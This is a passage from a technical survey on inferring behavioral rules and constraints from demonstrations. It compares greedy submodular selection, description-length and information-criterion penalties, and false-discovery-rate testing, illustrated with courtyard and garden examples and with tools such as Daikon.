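1. For every candidate, multiply its gain in g by (1 − 1/k)^(k−i−1) and subtract its price.
2. Find the candidate with the highest result.
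3. Accept it if the result is positive. Otherwise accept nothing in this round and go on to the next.

In the park, with k = 3, the algorithm finds all three short rules.

| Round | Weight on the gain | Result for a short rule | Result for the long rule | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.004 | −0.097 | A short rule |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.027 | −0.097 | A short rule |
| 3 | 1 | 0.060 | −0.130 | A short rule |

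If R is the set it returns and OPT is the set with the best score, the guarantee is

g(R) − c(R) ≥ (1 − 1/e) g(OPT) − c(OPT)

Harshaw and colleagues prove the guarantee by tracking the distorted score, (1 − 1/k)^(k−i) g(S) − c(S), which starts at zero or above and ends as the true score. As in the earlier proof, at least one rule in OPT does as well as the average. They use this to show that each round raises the distorted score by at least (1/k)(1 − 1/k)^(k−i−1) g(OPT) − c(OPT)/k. Summing over the k rounds gives the guarantee.

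The third step in each round works as a stopping criterion. It accepts a rule only if

gain > price / (1 − 1/k)^(k−i−1)

With k = 10, a rule's gain must be about 2.6 times its penalty in the first round. This multiple falls each round until, in the last round, the gain need only exceed the penalty. A rule rejected in one round may be accepted in a later one, but Scobee and Sastry's threshold stays fixed and their search ends at the first rejection.

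The changing weight helps only if penalties differ, for example because longer rules have larger ones. If every rule has the same penalty, the weight doesn't affect which candidate comes first. Distorted greedy then accepts rules in the same order as plain greedy selection, but may accept fewer. If plain greedy selection continues as long as the gain exceeds the penalty, it scores at least as well, so it has the same guarantee. In the garden, with a penalty of 0.15 per rule, both methods accept only the gravel rule and score 0.17, while the best set, the orchard and pond rules, would score 0.30.

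Harshaw and colleagues tested their method, distorted greedy, on an email network of about 1,000 people. The task was to choose people who had together written to as many others as possible, with a penalty for each person chosen. Distorted greedy beat plain greedy selection at every list size. In a test that chose measurements from housing data, plain greedy selection stopped improving after seven items, while their algorithms went on to find better sets. Without a limit on the number of items, however, plain greedy selection did better on the housing data than their faster version, which considers one random candidate per round.

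The guarantee becomes empty when the price of the best set reaches about 63% of its benefit, because the right-hand side is then zero or less. Qi (2022), in *On Maximizing Sums of Non-monotone Submodular and Linear Functions*, describes a more flexible family of guarantees,

(1 − e^(−β)) g(OPT) − β c(OPT)

for any β of zero or more, and reports that this trade-off is the best possible. If the price takes 70% of the benefit, setting β to 0.35 still guarantees about a sixth of the best score.

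In *Curvature Beyond Positivity*, Chen and Kuhnle (2026) instead change the algorithm so that, after each greedy addition, it removes any earlier item whose contribution no longer exceeds its penalty. In the garden, with a penalty of 0.05 per rule, greedy selection accepts all three rules. The gravel rule then covers nothing that the other two don't, so the algorithm removes it and the score rises from 0.45 to 0.50. This gets rid of a false rule, but only because the rule is redundant. The terrace rule in the courtyard overlaps with no other rule, so the same procedure would keep it at any penalty below 0.02.

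Their method is guaranteed to reach a fraction of the best score, even when some sets score below zero. The fraction depends on curvature, a measure of how sharply returns diminish along the path the algorithm takes, so the observer can't know it before running the algorithm. On small coverage problems where the penalty subtracted from the score was 68% of the best set's benefit, their method reached 84% of the best score on average and distorted greedy reached 78%. The curvature guarantee was 37%, while Harshaw and colleagues' bound was below zero.

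Some observers may prefer to cap the list's total length rather than apply a penalty for length. The usual greedy method then repeatedly adds the rule with the most benefit per unit of length, and finally keeps either the resulting list or the best single rule, whichever has more benefit. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, prove that this method achieves at least 0.429 of the best possible benefit. The guarantee drops to 0.358 if the method stops at the first rule that doesn't fit, so it's worth checking whether a shorter rule still fits. *PC-SubMax* (2026), a paper on shortening prompts for language models, combines a cap with a penalty and guarantees half the best set's benefit, minus that set's full penalty.

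### Aiming for a target coverage

Sets of rules with the same score can differ in ways the observer cares about. Feldman and Kuhnle (2025), in *Bicriteria Submodular Maximization*, point out that a set with a high benefit and a high cost can have the same score as one with a low benefit and a low cost. In the courtyard, at a price of 0.10, the lawn rule alone scores 0.20, the same as the lawn and gate rules together.

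The observer can instead fix the coverage in advance and look for the shortest or cheapest list that reaches it, a problem known as submodular cover. The greedy algorithm then stops when it reaches the target. *The Online Submodular Cover Problem* (2025) gives Laurence Wolsey's 1982 bound for reaching the full coverage of the pool. The greedy list costs at most

1 + ln(f_max / f_min)

times as much as the cheapest one, where f_max is the largest gain that any single rule can make and f_min is the smallest gain above zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee better unless P = NP. In the garden, the largest gain is 0.32 and the smallest is 0.14, so the bound is about 1.83. The greedy list has three rules where two would do, which is 1.5 times as many.

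If the target is slightly below full coverage, the bound no longer depends on the smallest gain. Feldman and Kuhnle show that greedy selection can reach a fraction 1 − ε of full coverage at no more than 1 + ln(1/ε) times the lowest cost of full coverage, and that no improvement could lower this factor by more than 1. The logarithm again comes from the shrinking gap. If k rules suffice for full coverage, each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so about k ln(1/ε) steps reduce it to a fraction ε of full coverage. For a target of 95%, the bound is about four times the lowest cost of full coverage.

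It is hard to know what target to set. The courtyard's unbroken candidates together cover 0.44, and reaching that figure takes all four rules, including the false one. With a target of 0.40, selection stops after the lawn and the gate. The real rules cover 0.42. An observer who knew that would correctly stop at three rules, but would still have to guess between the fountain and the terrace for the third.

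## Charging a price for each rule

The penalties in the park and garden examples were arbitrary. Information theory offers one way to choose how much to subtract from the fit for each rule. Suppose the observer has to send the record of the 20 courtyard walks to a colleague who knows the base model. Probable events can have short codes, so a rule that makes every walk more probable also shortens the record. But the observer has to send the rule too, so it is worth sending only if it shortens the record by more than the rule's own length.

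This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. *Seqret* (2025), a method for finding rules in sequences of events, applies it in its plainest form by looking for the rules that minimize

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the rules and L(D | M) is the number it takes to state the data given the rules.

### Code lengths and priors

In a usable code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. A fraction 2^−L of all possible bit strings start with a given codeword of L bits. No string starts with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. If L(C) is the length of the codeword for a rule set C, the observer can therefore treat 2^−L(C) as the prior probability of C, its probability before anyone observed the behavior. Conversely, *Quantifying Overfitting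 along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) notes that every prior P has a matching code whose codeword lengths are within one bit of −log₂ P(C).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of C after the observations is proportional to P(C) × P(D | C). Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln P(C | D) = −ln P(C) − ln P(D | C) + constant

The first term on the right is the length of the rules and the second is the length of the record, so the most probable rule set gives the shortest total description. With natural logarithms, these lengths are in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The gains in fit for the courtyard are already in nats.

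Suppose the observer thinks that each of M candidate rules has the same probability π of being in force, independently of the others. Each rule added to a set then multiplies the set's prior by π/(1 − π), so its price is

price = ln[(1 − π) / π]

An observer who expects three of the courtyard's 50 candidates to be in force has π = 0.06 and a price of 2.75. The price is zero for a rule with even odds and negative for a rule that is more likely than not.

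### The case for making rules pay

The best argument for penalizing each added rule is that few rule sets are short, so it is unlikely that one of them would fit the data very well by luck. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

Suppose that the base model is right and none of the candidate rules is in force. A rule set with a total gain of g nats then goes unbroken with probability e^−g. For a set of length L nats to beat its length by at least m nats, g must be at least L + m, so the probability that the set does this is at most e^−L × e^−m. By Kraft's inequality, the terms e^−L sum to at most 1 over all rule sets. The chance that any set beats its length by at least m nats is therefore at most e^−m, however large the pool of candidate rules, as long as the observer chose the code before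 looking at the data.

Naming one of the courtyard's 50 candidate rules takes ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The lawn rule gains 7.13 nats, which leaves a margin of 3.22 nats. If the courtyard had no rules, the chance of at least one candidate doing this well would be at most 0.04.

### Three prices

Statisticians have two standard penalties for a more complicated model. The penalty for each parameter is 1 nat under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and half of ln N under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where N is the number of observations. Both were developed for models with adjustable numbers, such as the slope of a line.

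Hirotugu Akaike considered how much a model's fit overstates its success on new data. Tuning a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the data at hand by half a nat on average and lowers that of new data by about as much, so AIC subtracts the difference, 1 nat, for each parameter. Gideon Schwarz, who derived BIC, averaged the likelihood over all the values a parameter might have. With N observations, only a range of values about 1/√N wide fits well, so the average is lower than the peak by a factor of about √N. BIC therefore subtracts the logarithm of √N, which is half of ln N, for each parameter.

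Neither derivation carries over directly to a rule that is either on or off, because such a rule has no parameter to tune. The base model already fixes the share of behavior that the gate rule forbids. A false rule's loss on new data becomes infinite at the first violation, and a correction of 1 nat can't account for that. Schwarz's factor of √N also disappears, because there is no range of values to average over. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) draws the underlying distinction between a single probability distribution, which determines a code, and a family of distributions with an adjustable parameter, which does not. Once the base model is fixed, each set of on-off rules gives a single distribution, and the only extra code length is the length needed to name the set.

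Some hard rules do have an adjustable number, such as a speed limit, but BIC's penalty is too small even for these. The fastest of N drivers usually comes within about 1/N of the limit, so the data determine the limit much more precisely than to within 1/√N, and the corresponding penalty is about ln N.

The third price, ln M for naming one of M candidates, suits on-off rules directly. M has to count the whole pool, including the 46 courtyard candidates that people broke. An observer who counted only the four survivors would set the price at ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and accept the gate rule. But nobody knew in advance which four would survive, so no one could have used a code with only four codewords. The observer can lower the price slightly because the order of the rules doesn't matter. Naming two rules out of 50 takes 7.11 nats, of which the second rule adds 3.20, still just above the gate rule's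 gain of 3.08.

### The prices in the courtyard

The table applies the three prices to the courtyard. The third column converts each price into the number of rules that an observer with the matching prior would expect to be in force. The last two columns show how many walks the fountain rule needs to offset its price, and the chance that the terrace, untouched for the first 20 walks, is still untouched by then. If it is, the observer also accepts the false terrace rule.

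| Price per rule | Nats at 20 walks | Rules expected among 50 | Accepted after 20 walks | Walks until the fountain rule passes | Chance the terrace rule passes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, 1 | 1.00 | 13.4 | Lawn, gate | 30 | 0.70 |
| BIC, half of ln N | 1.50 | 9.1 | Lawn, gate | 61 | 0.24 |
| Naming, ln 50 | 3.91 | 1.0 | Lawn | 116 | 0.03 |

After 20 walks, AIC and BIC give the better answer because they keep two real rules, while the naming price keeps one. The naming price would accept the gate rule after 26 walks. It does better on the fountain rule, because AIC and BIC, with their lower prices, accept that rule while the terrace rule is still fairly likely to be accepted too.

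If nobody has touched the fountain after 200 walks, its rule has a total gain of about 6.8, which exceeds both BIC's price, now 2.65, and the naming price of ln 50, or 3.91. The chance that the terrace would still be untouched is only about 1 in 550, so all three prices almost certainly lead to the correct three rules. Scobee and Sastry's threshold would still reject the fountain rule, because it requires the same gain per walk however many walks there are, whereas a fixed total price requires less gain per walk as walks accumulate. At the naming price, a rule must forbid 17.8% of the remaining behavior to pass after 20 walks, but only 1.9% after 200.

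The falling threshold no longer protects against errors in the base model. In the muddy corner example, 300 walks give the false ban a total gain of about 9.1, so the ban passes at all three prices. The bound on lucky fits doesn't help, because it assumes that the base model is right.

BIC's penalty for each rule rises from 1.50 at 20 walks to 2.65 at 200, which corresponds to lowering the rule's prior probability from 0.18 to 0.07. This is an odd prior, because more people walking through a courtyard is no reason to think its owner made fewer rules.

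### Paying by length

Real systems usually charge for a rule's length instead of charging every rule the same. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, had a program learn what happens when a simulated robot gripper picks up and puts down blocks. Its rules predict the effects of actions and don't forbid anything, but the problem of choosing how many to accept is the same. The score of a rule set R is

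S(R) = (log-likelihood of the observed effects) − 0.5 × (number of literals in R)

A literal is one elementary statement, such as "block X is clear". The search starts with a single default rule that treats every change as noise. At each step it tries eleven kinds of edit, including adding, altering and dropping rules, and makes the edit that raises the score most. It stops when no edit raises the score.

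In a worked example with three observations, the score rises from −21 to −10.443, then to −10.102 and finally to −4.602. The second edit adds one literal, which carries a penalty of 0.5, and still raises the score by 0.341. The example uses base-10 logarithms, so the penalty is about 1.15 nats per literal, and a literal must make the observations more than about 3.2 times as probable to raise the score. Pasula and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 without deriving it and suggest that cross-validation could set it instead. Counting literals did no worse than the other penalties they tried informally.

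RIPPER, a program for learning classification rules that William Cohen published in 1995, computes the total description length of the rules and the examples after adding each rule. It stops only when this total is more than 64 bits (about 44 nats) above the lowest value so far. This margin lets the search continue through a run of rules that haven't yet shortened the description. After stopping, RIPPER goes back through the list, starting with the newest rule, and deletes any rule whose removal shortens the description.

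### When nobody breaks a rule

RIPPER learns from examples that belong to a class and examples that don't, but an observer of lawful behavior usually sees only compliance. If the observer then calculates the data's length by counting only a rule set's errors, the empty set always wins, because it makes no errors and is the shortest. The data term has to favor rules that narrow down what people might have done, as the likelihood does in the courtyard.

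*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) penalizes overly general rules using minimum message length, a close relative of minimum description length (MDL). It reports better results than a standard MDL method on several mixes of positive and negative examples, including sets with only positive ones.

The opposite problem arises when a method favors narrow rules and doesn't penalize long ones. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) gave 930 candidate task rules equal prior probability. They prove that if two candidates fit the same demonstrations and one permits only a subset of what the other permits, the stricter one scores at least as well. From five demonstrations on a grid, their method correctly inferred that a robot that has been in water must dry off before recharging. It avoided overfitting because the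 grammar that generated the candidates allowed only fairly simple formulas, which couldn't ban everything absent from the demonstrations.

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues put a price on length. Their candidates are finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of events and accept or reject it, and there are infinitely many of them. The method looks for the automaton φ with the lowest

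U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × surprise(φ)

where size is the length of the automaton's binary code and surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. With θ set to 1, each bit of size costs 1 nat, somewhat more than the 0.69 that the equivalence between codes and priors implies.

Given the rules about recharging and avoiding lava, the method found a probable automaton from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six iterations. It again recovered the rule about drying off. The best automata still treated some sequences that the grid made indistinguishable differently from the true one, and many of these alternatives had exactly the same score.

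### A prior that rewards extra rules

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses a prior that instead rewards adding rules. The rules are formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always p" or "q must not happen until p". Each candidate for a condition that must always hold, or an event that must eventually happen, has a prior probability of 0.8. By the formula above, its price is −1.39 nats, which is a bonus. Each clause also doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the whole formula, no matter how much behavior the clause forbids. A clause that no demonstration violates therefore always improves the score, and only the choice of candidates limits the list of rules.

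Shah, Kamath and colleagues compared several priors for rules about order. Six people set a dinner table in 71 demonstrations, and the true rules required the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With a prior that arranged the steps in separate chains, the correct specification was always among the five most probable. With a prior that favored longer sequences, the program inferred extra rules. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the best formula required the fork before the spoon, an order people had followed in all but four. The researchers had set the penalty so that one violation would cancel four satisfying demonstrations, and four violations were too few to exclude the rule. They regard such extra rules as harmless in the sense that a robot obeying them still sets the table correctly.

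### Leaving the price open

An observer can also postpone deciding how much better a rule must fit to justify added complexity. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) treats fit and complexity as separate goals. It measures fit by comparing how many time steps the observed agent and a randomly acting agent would each have to skip to satisfy a formula, and complexity by counting the formula's symbols. The program returns every formula that no other formula beats on both measures, and the user picks one.

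In one test, a vacuum-cleaning robot had to manage its battery. The three most informative results show how much an extra symbol helps, and lower scores mean a better fit.

| Formula | Symbols | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The room is always clean | 2 | −72.74 |
| The room is always clean eventually | 3 | −75.16 |
| At every step, the room is clean at the next step or the robot has just vacuumed | 5 | −75.65 |

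The third symbol improves the score by 2.41, and the next two improve it by only about 0.24 each. Any penalty per symbol between those figures selects the middle formula, so the user doesn't need a precise value. The formula that Kasenberg and Scheutz had given the robot never appeared in the results. It has five symbols and scores −75.11, so the middle formula is shorter and fits better. They say the shorter formula arguably describes the behavior better, since it leads to identical runs. That is reasonable for this room, but the two formulas could lead to different behavior elsewhere.

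Counting symbols didn't help when a true rule and an absurd one were equally short. In a second test, an agent kept trying to reach a good state but rarely succeeded. When Kasenberg and Scheutz judged the agent by the states it reached, "always good" and "always false" had the same score and length, and the absurd formula won in 18 of 20 runs. When they judged the agent by its actions instead, the correct formula appeared in all 20 runs.

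### A price that rises with length

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, let a genetic algorithm evolve temporal-logic constraints for robots. The name stands for inverse logic-constraint learning. A formula scores well if it rules out many runs by robots trained under earlier guesses, and its score drops to zero if any expert demonstration violates it. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty proportional to

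(number of nodes − 2)²

where the nodes are the formula's operators and elementary conditions. A third node adds 1 unit to the penalty and a tenth adds 15, whereas in an ordinary code each symbol costs about the same. The penalty is also proportional to the average score of the current population, so it stays in scale as the formulas improve. A separate limit keeps the random formulas at the start to a depth of three, although later changes can make them deeper.

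The learned formulas resembled the true ones. In a navigation task, the true constraint kept the robot more than 0.2 units from red regions, and the learned one kept it more than 0.205 units away. For inserting a peg into a shallow hole, the learned formula also limited the peg's tilt to 39.44 degrees, which the true one did not, so the penalty did not remove every unnecessary condition. For the example formulas, robots that obeyed the learned constraint violated the true one in 7.8% of runs on average. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Pasula and colleagues report results without the length penalty, so we can't tell how many false conditions it kept out.

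### Length depends on the language

The main objection to all these prices is that a rule's length depends on the language the observer writes it in. If the courtyard's pool of candidate rules again has one for each quarter of the lawn instead of one for the whole lawn, it holds 53 candidates at a price of 3.97 each. An observer with a word for "lawn" accepts the ban after 11 walks, but an observer with words only for the quarters accepts none of the four bans until the 46th walk, although people avoid the same grass in both cases.

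Even within one language, the same rule can be written as formulas of different lengths. For the vacuum robot, Kasenberg and Scheutz's program found a five-symbol formula logically equivalent to "the room is always clean eventually", which takes three symbols. It kept the longer formula in two runs because that formula scored 0.0003 better, presumably through rounding. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues separate a rule from the formula that expresses it because a penalty on formulas is not automatically a sensible prior over rules.

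The usual reply is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If two general-purpose languages can each describe the other, their shortest programs for the same output differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of the translation. In the courtyard, an observer can define "lawn" by listing its four quarters, which takes at most about 15.9 nats. The gain from the lawn rule grows by 0.357 nats with every walk, so it eventually exceeds any fixed length. After only 20 walks, though, the gain is 7.13 nats, and whether to add the rule still depends on the language.

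A stronger reply is that the bound on lucky fits holds in every language, provided the observer chooses the language before seeing the data. A poor choice delays the discovery of real rules but doesn't weaken the protection against coincidence. That protection can fail if the observer invents words afterward without counting their definitions toward the length of the rule. For example, a single word for "everything that nobody did" would make the most overfitted rule of all very short.

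Pasula and colleagues apply this kind of penalty to new concepts. Their program can define new concepts, such as the height of a stack, from old ones, but each distinct concept that the rules use lowers the score. Starting from little more than the relation "on", the program rediscovered all six concepts the researchers had coded by hand for comparison. The researchers then had a planner use the learned rules to build tall stacks. A human operator earned an average reward of 16.2, and doing nothing earned 9.2. The program with learned concepts came close to the human, while a version limited to the traditional vocabulary for such problems, which lacks a word for height, did about as badly as doing nothing.

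An observer with few demonstrations still has to choose a starting vocabulary, based on a judgment about which rules people tend to make. That judgment is fairly easy to defend for a courtyard, because signs usually say "keep off the grass" and seldom mention the northeast quarter. But it doesn't help the observer choose between a rule about the fountain and one about the terrace, because both are equally easy to name.

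## Limiting the share of false rules

An observer who penalizes each added rule has to choose a prior or a language, and may still not know how often the accepted rules will be false. In statistical testing, the observer first chooses a tolerable rate of false rules, say 5%, then works out how strong the evidence for each rule must be to stay within it.

The best argument for this approach is that an error rate is easy to interpret in any setting. The owner of a courtyard or a robot can understand and argue about the standard "on average, at most one accepted rule in 20 should be false", whereas a threshold of 0.1 on the gain in fit is hard to interpret for a new problem. The observer also doesn't need a prior probability for any rule, and the evidence required depends on the number of demonstrations and candidates, as it should.

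### Two error rates

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, here that people are free to break the rule. The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong as the observed evidence if the null hypothesis is true. For a rule that nobody was seen breaking, it is the probability that every observed walk would comply by chance. In the courtyard, the p-value is about 0.0008 for the lawn, 0.046 for the gate and 0.51 for the fountain. The gate's p-value assumes that the lawn rule is in force, and would otherwise be 0.12.

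With 50 candidate rules, some small p-values are likely to occur by chance. Statisticians measure the risk of accepting false rules in two ways. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of accepting at least one false rule. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rules among those accepted, counting the share as zero if the observer accepts none. An FDR of 5% is an average over many repetitions of the whole study, so the list from any one study can contain a larger share.

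*QuTE* (2022), a paper on testing in sensor networks, suggests controlling the FWER where a false discovery would have extremely serious consequences. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerable error rate by the number of tests. It works even if the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. In the courtyard, dividing 5% by 50 gives a limit of 0.001 for each test, and only the lawn rule passes.

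A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a total gain of 6.91 nats, which is the 3.91 nats needed to name one of 50 candidates plus a margin of 3.00 nats for the 5% error rate. The Bonferroni correction is therefore stricter than requiring only the nats needed to name the candidate. With many hypotheses, the correction makes very few discoveries, as *QuTE* explains, and this led Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, among others, to propose controlling the FDR instead.

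### Testing rules in order

Benjamini and Hochberg's method can accept any subset of the candidates, but greedy selection produces an ordered list, and the observer only has to decide where to cut it. G'Sell, Wager and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Selection Procedures and False Discovery Rate Control*, designed a method called ForwardStop for such lists. It accepts the first k items, where k is the largest number for which

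−[ln(1 − p₁) + … + ln(1 − p_k)] / k ≤ α

and α is the target FDR. If a rule is false and its test is exact, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −ln(1 − p) then averages 1. For a real rule with strong evidence, the same quantity is close to 0. The sum therefore estimates how many of the first k rules are false, and dividing by k gives their estimated share.

In the courtyard, this estimate is 0.0008 for the lawn rule alone, 0.024 for the lawn and gate rules, 0.25 with the fountain rule added, and 0.36 for all four. At a target of 5%, ForwardStop keeps only the lawn and gate rules.

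Because ForwardStop takes an average, strong early items can allow it to accept weaker ones later. G'Sell and colleagues applied it to data on HIV drug resistance, with 1,005 subjects and 202 possible mutation sites. At a target of 20%, ForwardStop made 51 selections across six drugs, and earlier research supported 46 of them. Stopping at the first p-value above 20% produced only 31 selections, and earlier research supported 30 of them.

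The table compares three tests at 5%. As in the comparison of prices, the last two columns show how many walks the fountain rule needs to pass and the chance that the terrace is still untouched by then.

| Test | Accepted after 20 walks | Walks until the fountain rule passes | Chance the terrace is still untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni over 50 candidates | Lawn | 204 | 0.002 |
| Stop at the first p-value above 5% | Lawn, gate | 89 | 0.09 |
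| ForwardStop | Lawn, gate | 59 | 0.25 |

Only the Bonferroni correction accounts for the size of the candidate pool. The other two tests don't need to if the observer fixed the order of the rules before seeing the data, but greedy selection uses the data to choose the order.

### Picking the most striking candidate

The observer calculates the gate rule's p-value after greedy selection has picked that rule over every other candidate except the lawn rule. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that at least one of those candidates would have done as well by luck.

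Suppose ten of the candidates each forbade as much behavior as the gate rule, and people broke them independently. The chance that at least one would go unbroken by luck is about 37%, compared with 4.6% for the gate rule alone. Using 0.37 as the gate rule's p-value raises ForwardStop's estimate for the first two rules from 0.024 to 0.23, so the observer should keep only the lawn rule. Candidates that forbid less than the gate rule don't increase this p-value, because their gains could never have been as large.

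*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) studies the same effect in regression, where an analyst picks the best-scoring of several models. By the approximation used in the paper, the best of two equally useless models will look about 0.7 standard deviations better than the baseline, and the best of 50 will look 2.3 standard deviations better.

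Cross-validation, which scores a model on observations left out of the fitting, does not remove this bias. In a simulation with 100 observations and 100 candidate models, McLatchie and Vehtari found that choosing a model by its cross-validated score was unsafe until the one useful predictor had a true coefficient of about 0.3, enough to explain roughly 9% of the variation.

Forward search adds one predictor at a time, and the bias can build up because each step is a new selection. In a simulation with 100 predictors, 15 of them relevant, the bias became negligible once there were more than four times as many observations as predictors. By that ratio, the courtyard would need over 200 walks, though a ratio from one regression example may not carry over to on-off rules. McLatchie and Vehtari also estimate the bias, subtract it and choose the model size with the best corrected score. On four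 real datasets, the models chosen this way were smaller and predicted new data better than those chosen by the best uncorrected score.

### Repairing the p-values

One fix, selective inference, accounts for the search when calculating the p-value. *Selective Sequential Model Selection* (Fithian, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) compares the winning variable's score with the scores that winners would get if the current model were already correct. Its example has 442 diabetes patients and 64 candidate variables. With a target FDR of 10%, ForwardStop keeps 8 variables when it uses the corrected p-values, and would keep about 18 if it used the uncorrected p-values listed in the paper.

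An older correction leaves only 3 variables, partly because it loses power when strong variables are nearly tied to enter first. In one two-variable example of such a tie, it gives a p-value of 0.3, while the newer test gives 0.007. The older p-values also depend on one another, with a correlation of −0.48 between the first and second steps when neither variable matters. ForwardStop's guarantee requires the p-values of false items to be independent, and Fithian and colleagues prove that their test meets this condition.

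A simpler repair is to choose and order the rules using the first 20 walks, then test them on new walks. If 20 more people all stay off the lawn and avoid the gate, the p-values are again 0.0008 for the lawn rule and 0.046 for the gate rule, but the gate rule's p-value is now valid because the observer chose the rule before these people arrived. Splitting the original 20 walks into two groups of ten is less effective, because the gate rule's p-value on the second ten is 0.21 and ForwardStop keeps only the lawn rule.

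The observer can also simulate the whole search. In *Simulation-calibration testing for inference in Lasso regressions*, Pluntz, Dalmasso and colleagues (2024) generate artificial data in which only the variables already accepted affect the outcome. They run the selection on each artificial dataset and count how often the next variable enters at least as early as it did in the real data. They prove that this limits the risk of a false positive in linear models. Because the true effects of the accepted variables are unknown, they must adjust each artificial dataset to match the effects estimated from the real one.

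Rule inference avoids that complication if the observer knows the base model. To test the gate rule, the observer can simulate thousands of sets of 20 walks under the lawn rule. The corrected p-value is the share of sets in which some unbroken candidate gains at least as much as the gate rule did, 0.154 per walk.

### Tests of overlapping rules

Tests of overlapping rules are not independent, so false rules can pass in clusters. In the garden, visitors who avoid the orchard are also less likely to take the gravel path. If both were open, the chance that five visitors would all avoid both would be 4.6%, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 2.4%.

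Overlap also means that a small p-value for one rule may be evidence only that some rule is in force. Suppose again that the orchard and pond are closed and the path is open. After 20 visitors, the false rule against taking the path has a p-value of about 0.0004 and enters first. Correcting for searching three candidates would raise this to 0.0013 at most. The observer is right to reject the null hypothesis that no rule is in force, but this doesn't show that the path rule is real. Fithian and colleagues warn about the same mistake in regression, where a useless variable can have a small p-value if the model still lacks some useful ones.

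The observer could instead test each rule assuming all the other unbroken rules are in force. The path rule then forbids nothing new and has a p-value of 1, while the orchard and pond rules each have a p-value of about 0.0025. This gives the right answer in the garden, but it fails when two candidates forbid almost the same thing. Each then forbids almost nothing that the other doesn't, so the observer accepts neither, however strong the evidence that at least one is real.

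### Daikon's filter

Software engineers have used a similar test for over two decades. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that infers invariants, properties that always hold at a given point in the code, from a program's runs. Daikon discards a candidate as soon as a run violates it. For each remaining candidate, it calculates the probability that the property would appear by chance in random input, and reports the property only if that probability is below a limit.

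Suppose a variable x could take any of r equally likely values, including zero. The chance that x is never zero in n samples is

(1 − 1/r)^n

which is the courtyard formula with s = 1/r. With 100 possible values and a limit of 1%, Daikon needs 459 samples without a zero before it reports that x is never zero.

The filter removes a large share of the candidates that survive the test runs. *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants* (Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues, 2000) reports results for a set of textbook programs. Daikon started with 275,162 candidates, and the test runs violated 272,454 of them. Of the remaining 2,708, Daikon dropped 1,983 as possible coincidences and 207 as redundant, and reported 518.

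*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that a program verifier could prove over 95% of Daikon's properties, and that Daikon found over 90% of the properties the verifier needed. These figures are encouraging, but they reflect the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the filter.

Daikon applies its limit to each candidate separately, so it doesn't control the FWER or the FDR. Ernst and colleagues used a limit of 1% in their article but recommended a much smaller one in practice, since a system that checks millions of candidates could otherwise report thousands of false ones. Daikon's manual nevertheless gives a default confidence limit of 0.99, equivalent to 1%. In the courtyard, a 1% limit would keep only the lawn rule.

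Early versions of Daikon also counted some evidence more than once. If a variable stayed the same through several passes of a loop, each pass counted as a new sample, and coincidences began to look significant. Ernst and colleagues fixed this by counting a value again only after the program had set the variable again. An observer of people needs a similar precaution, because 20 walks by one person with a fixed habit are much weaker evidence than single walks by 20 people.

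A small p-value rules out coincidence only under the assumed model of chance. Daikon once reported that a stack, a type of list, never contained an empty entry, but only because the test runs never added one. For a similar reason, after 300 walks the false ban on cutting across the muddy corner passes the test even with a Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates.

### Error rates in rule learning

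No published method for learning norms or constraints appears to guarantee a limit on either error rate. Scobee and Sastry only counted false rules after inferring them. Glazier and colleagues did the same for soft rules, and highlighted results at a threshold of 0.2, which minimized their false positive rate. The case for controlling error rates in rule inference therefore rests mainly on work in regression and program analysis.

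Two recent papers address problems similar to rule inference. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) controls both the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate (FDR) while monitoring whether agents depart from a given strategy, but the observer has to know the strategy in advance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) argues that when AI agents search for unknown behaviors in other AI models, they should guarantee that the FDR stays within a chosen limit. This is closer to rule inference because the list of discoveries isn't fixed beforehand, but a behavior that a model exhibits isn't necessarily a rule it follows.

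Constraint learners could use at least the Bonferroni correction with little extra work. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm already calculates the share of predicted behavior that each candidate rule forbids, and the correction otherwise needs only the number of independent demonstrations and the number of candidate rules.

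## Keeping probabilities instead of choosing a set

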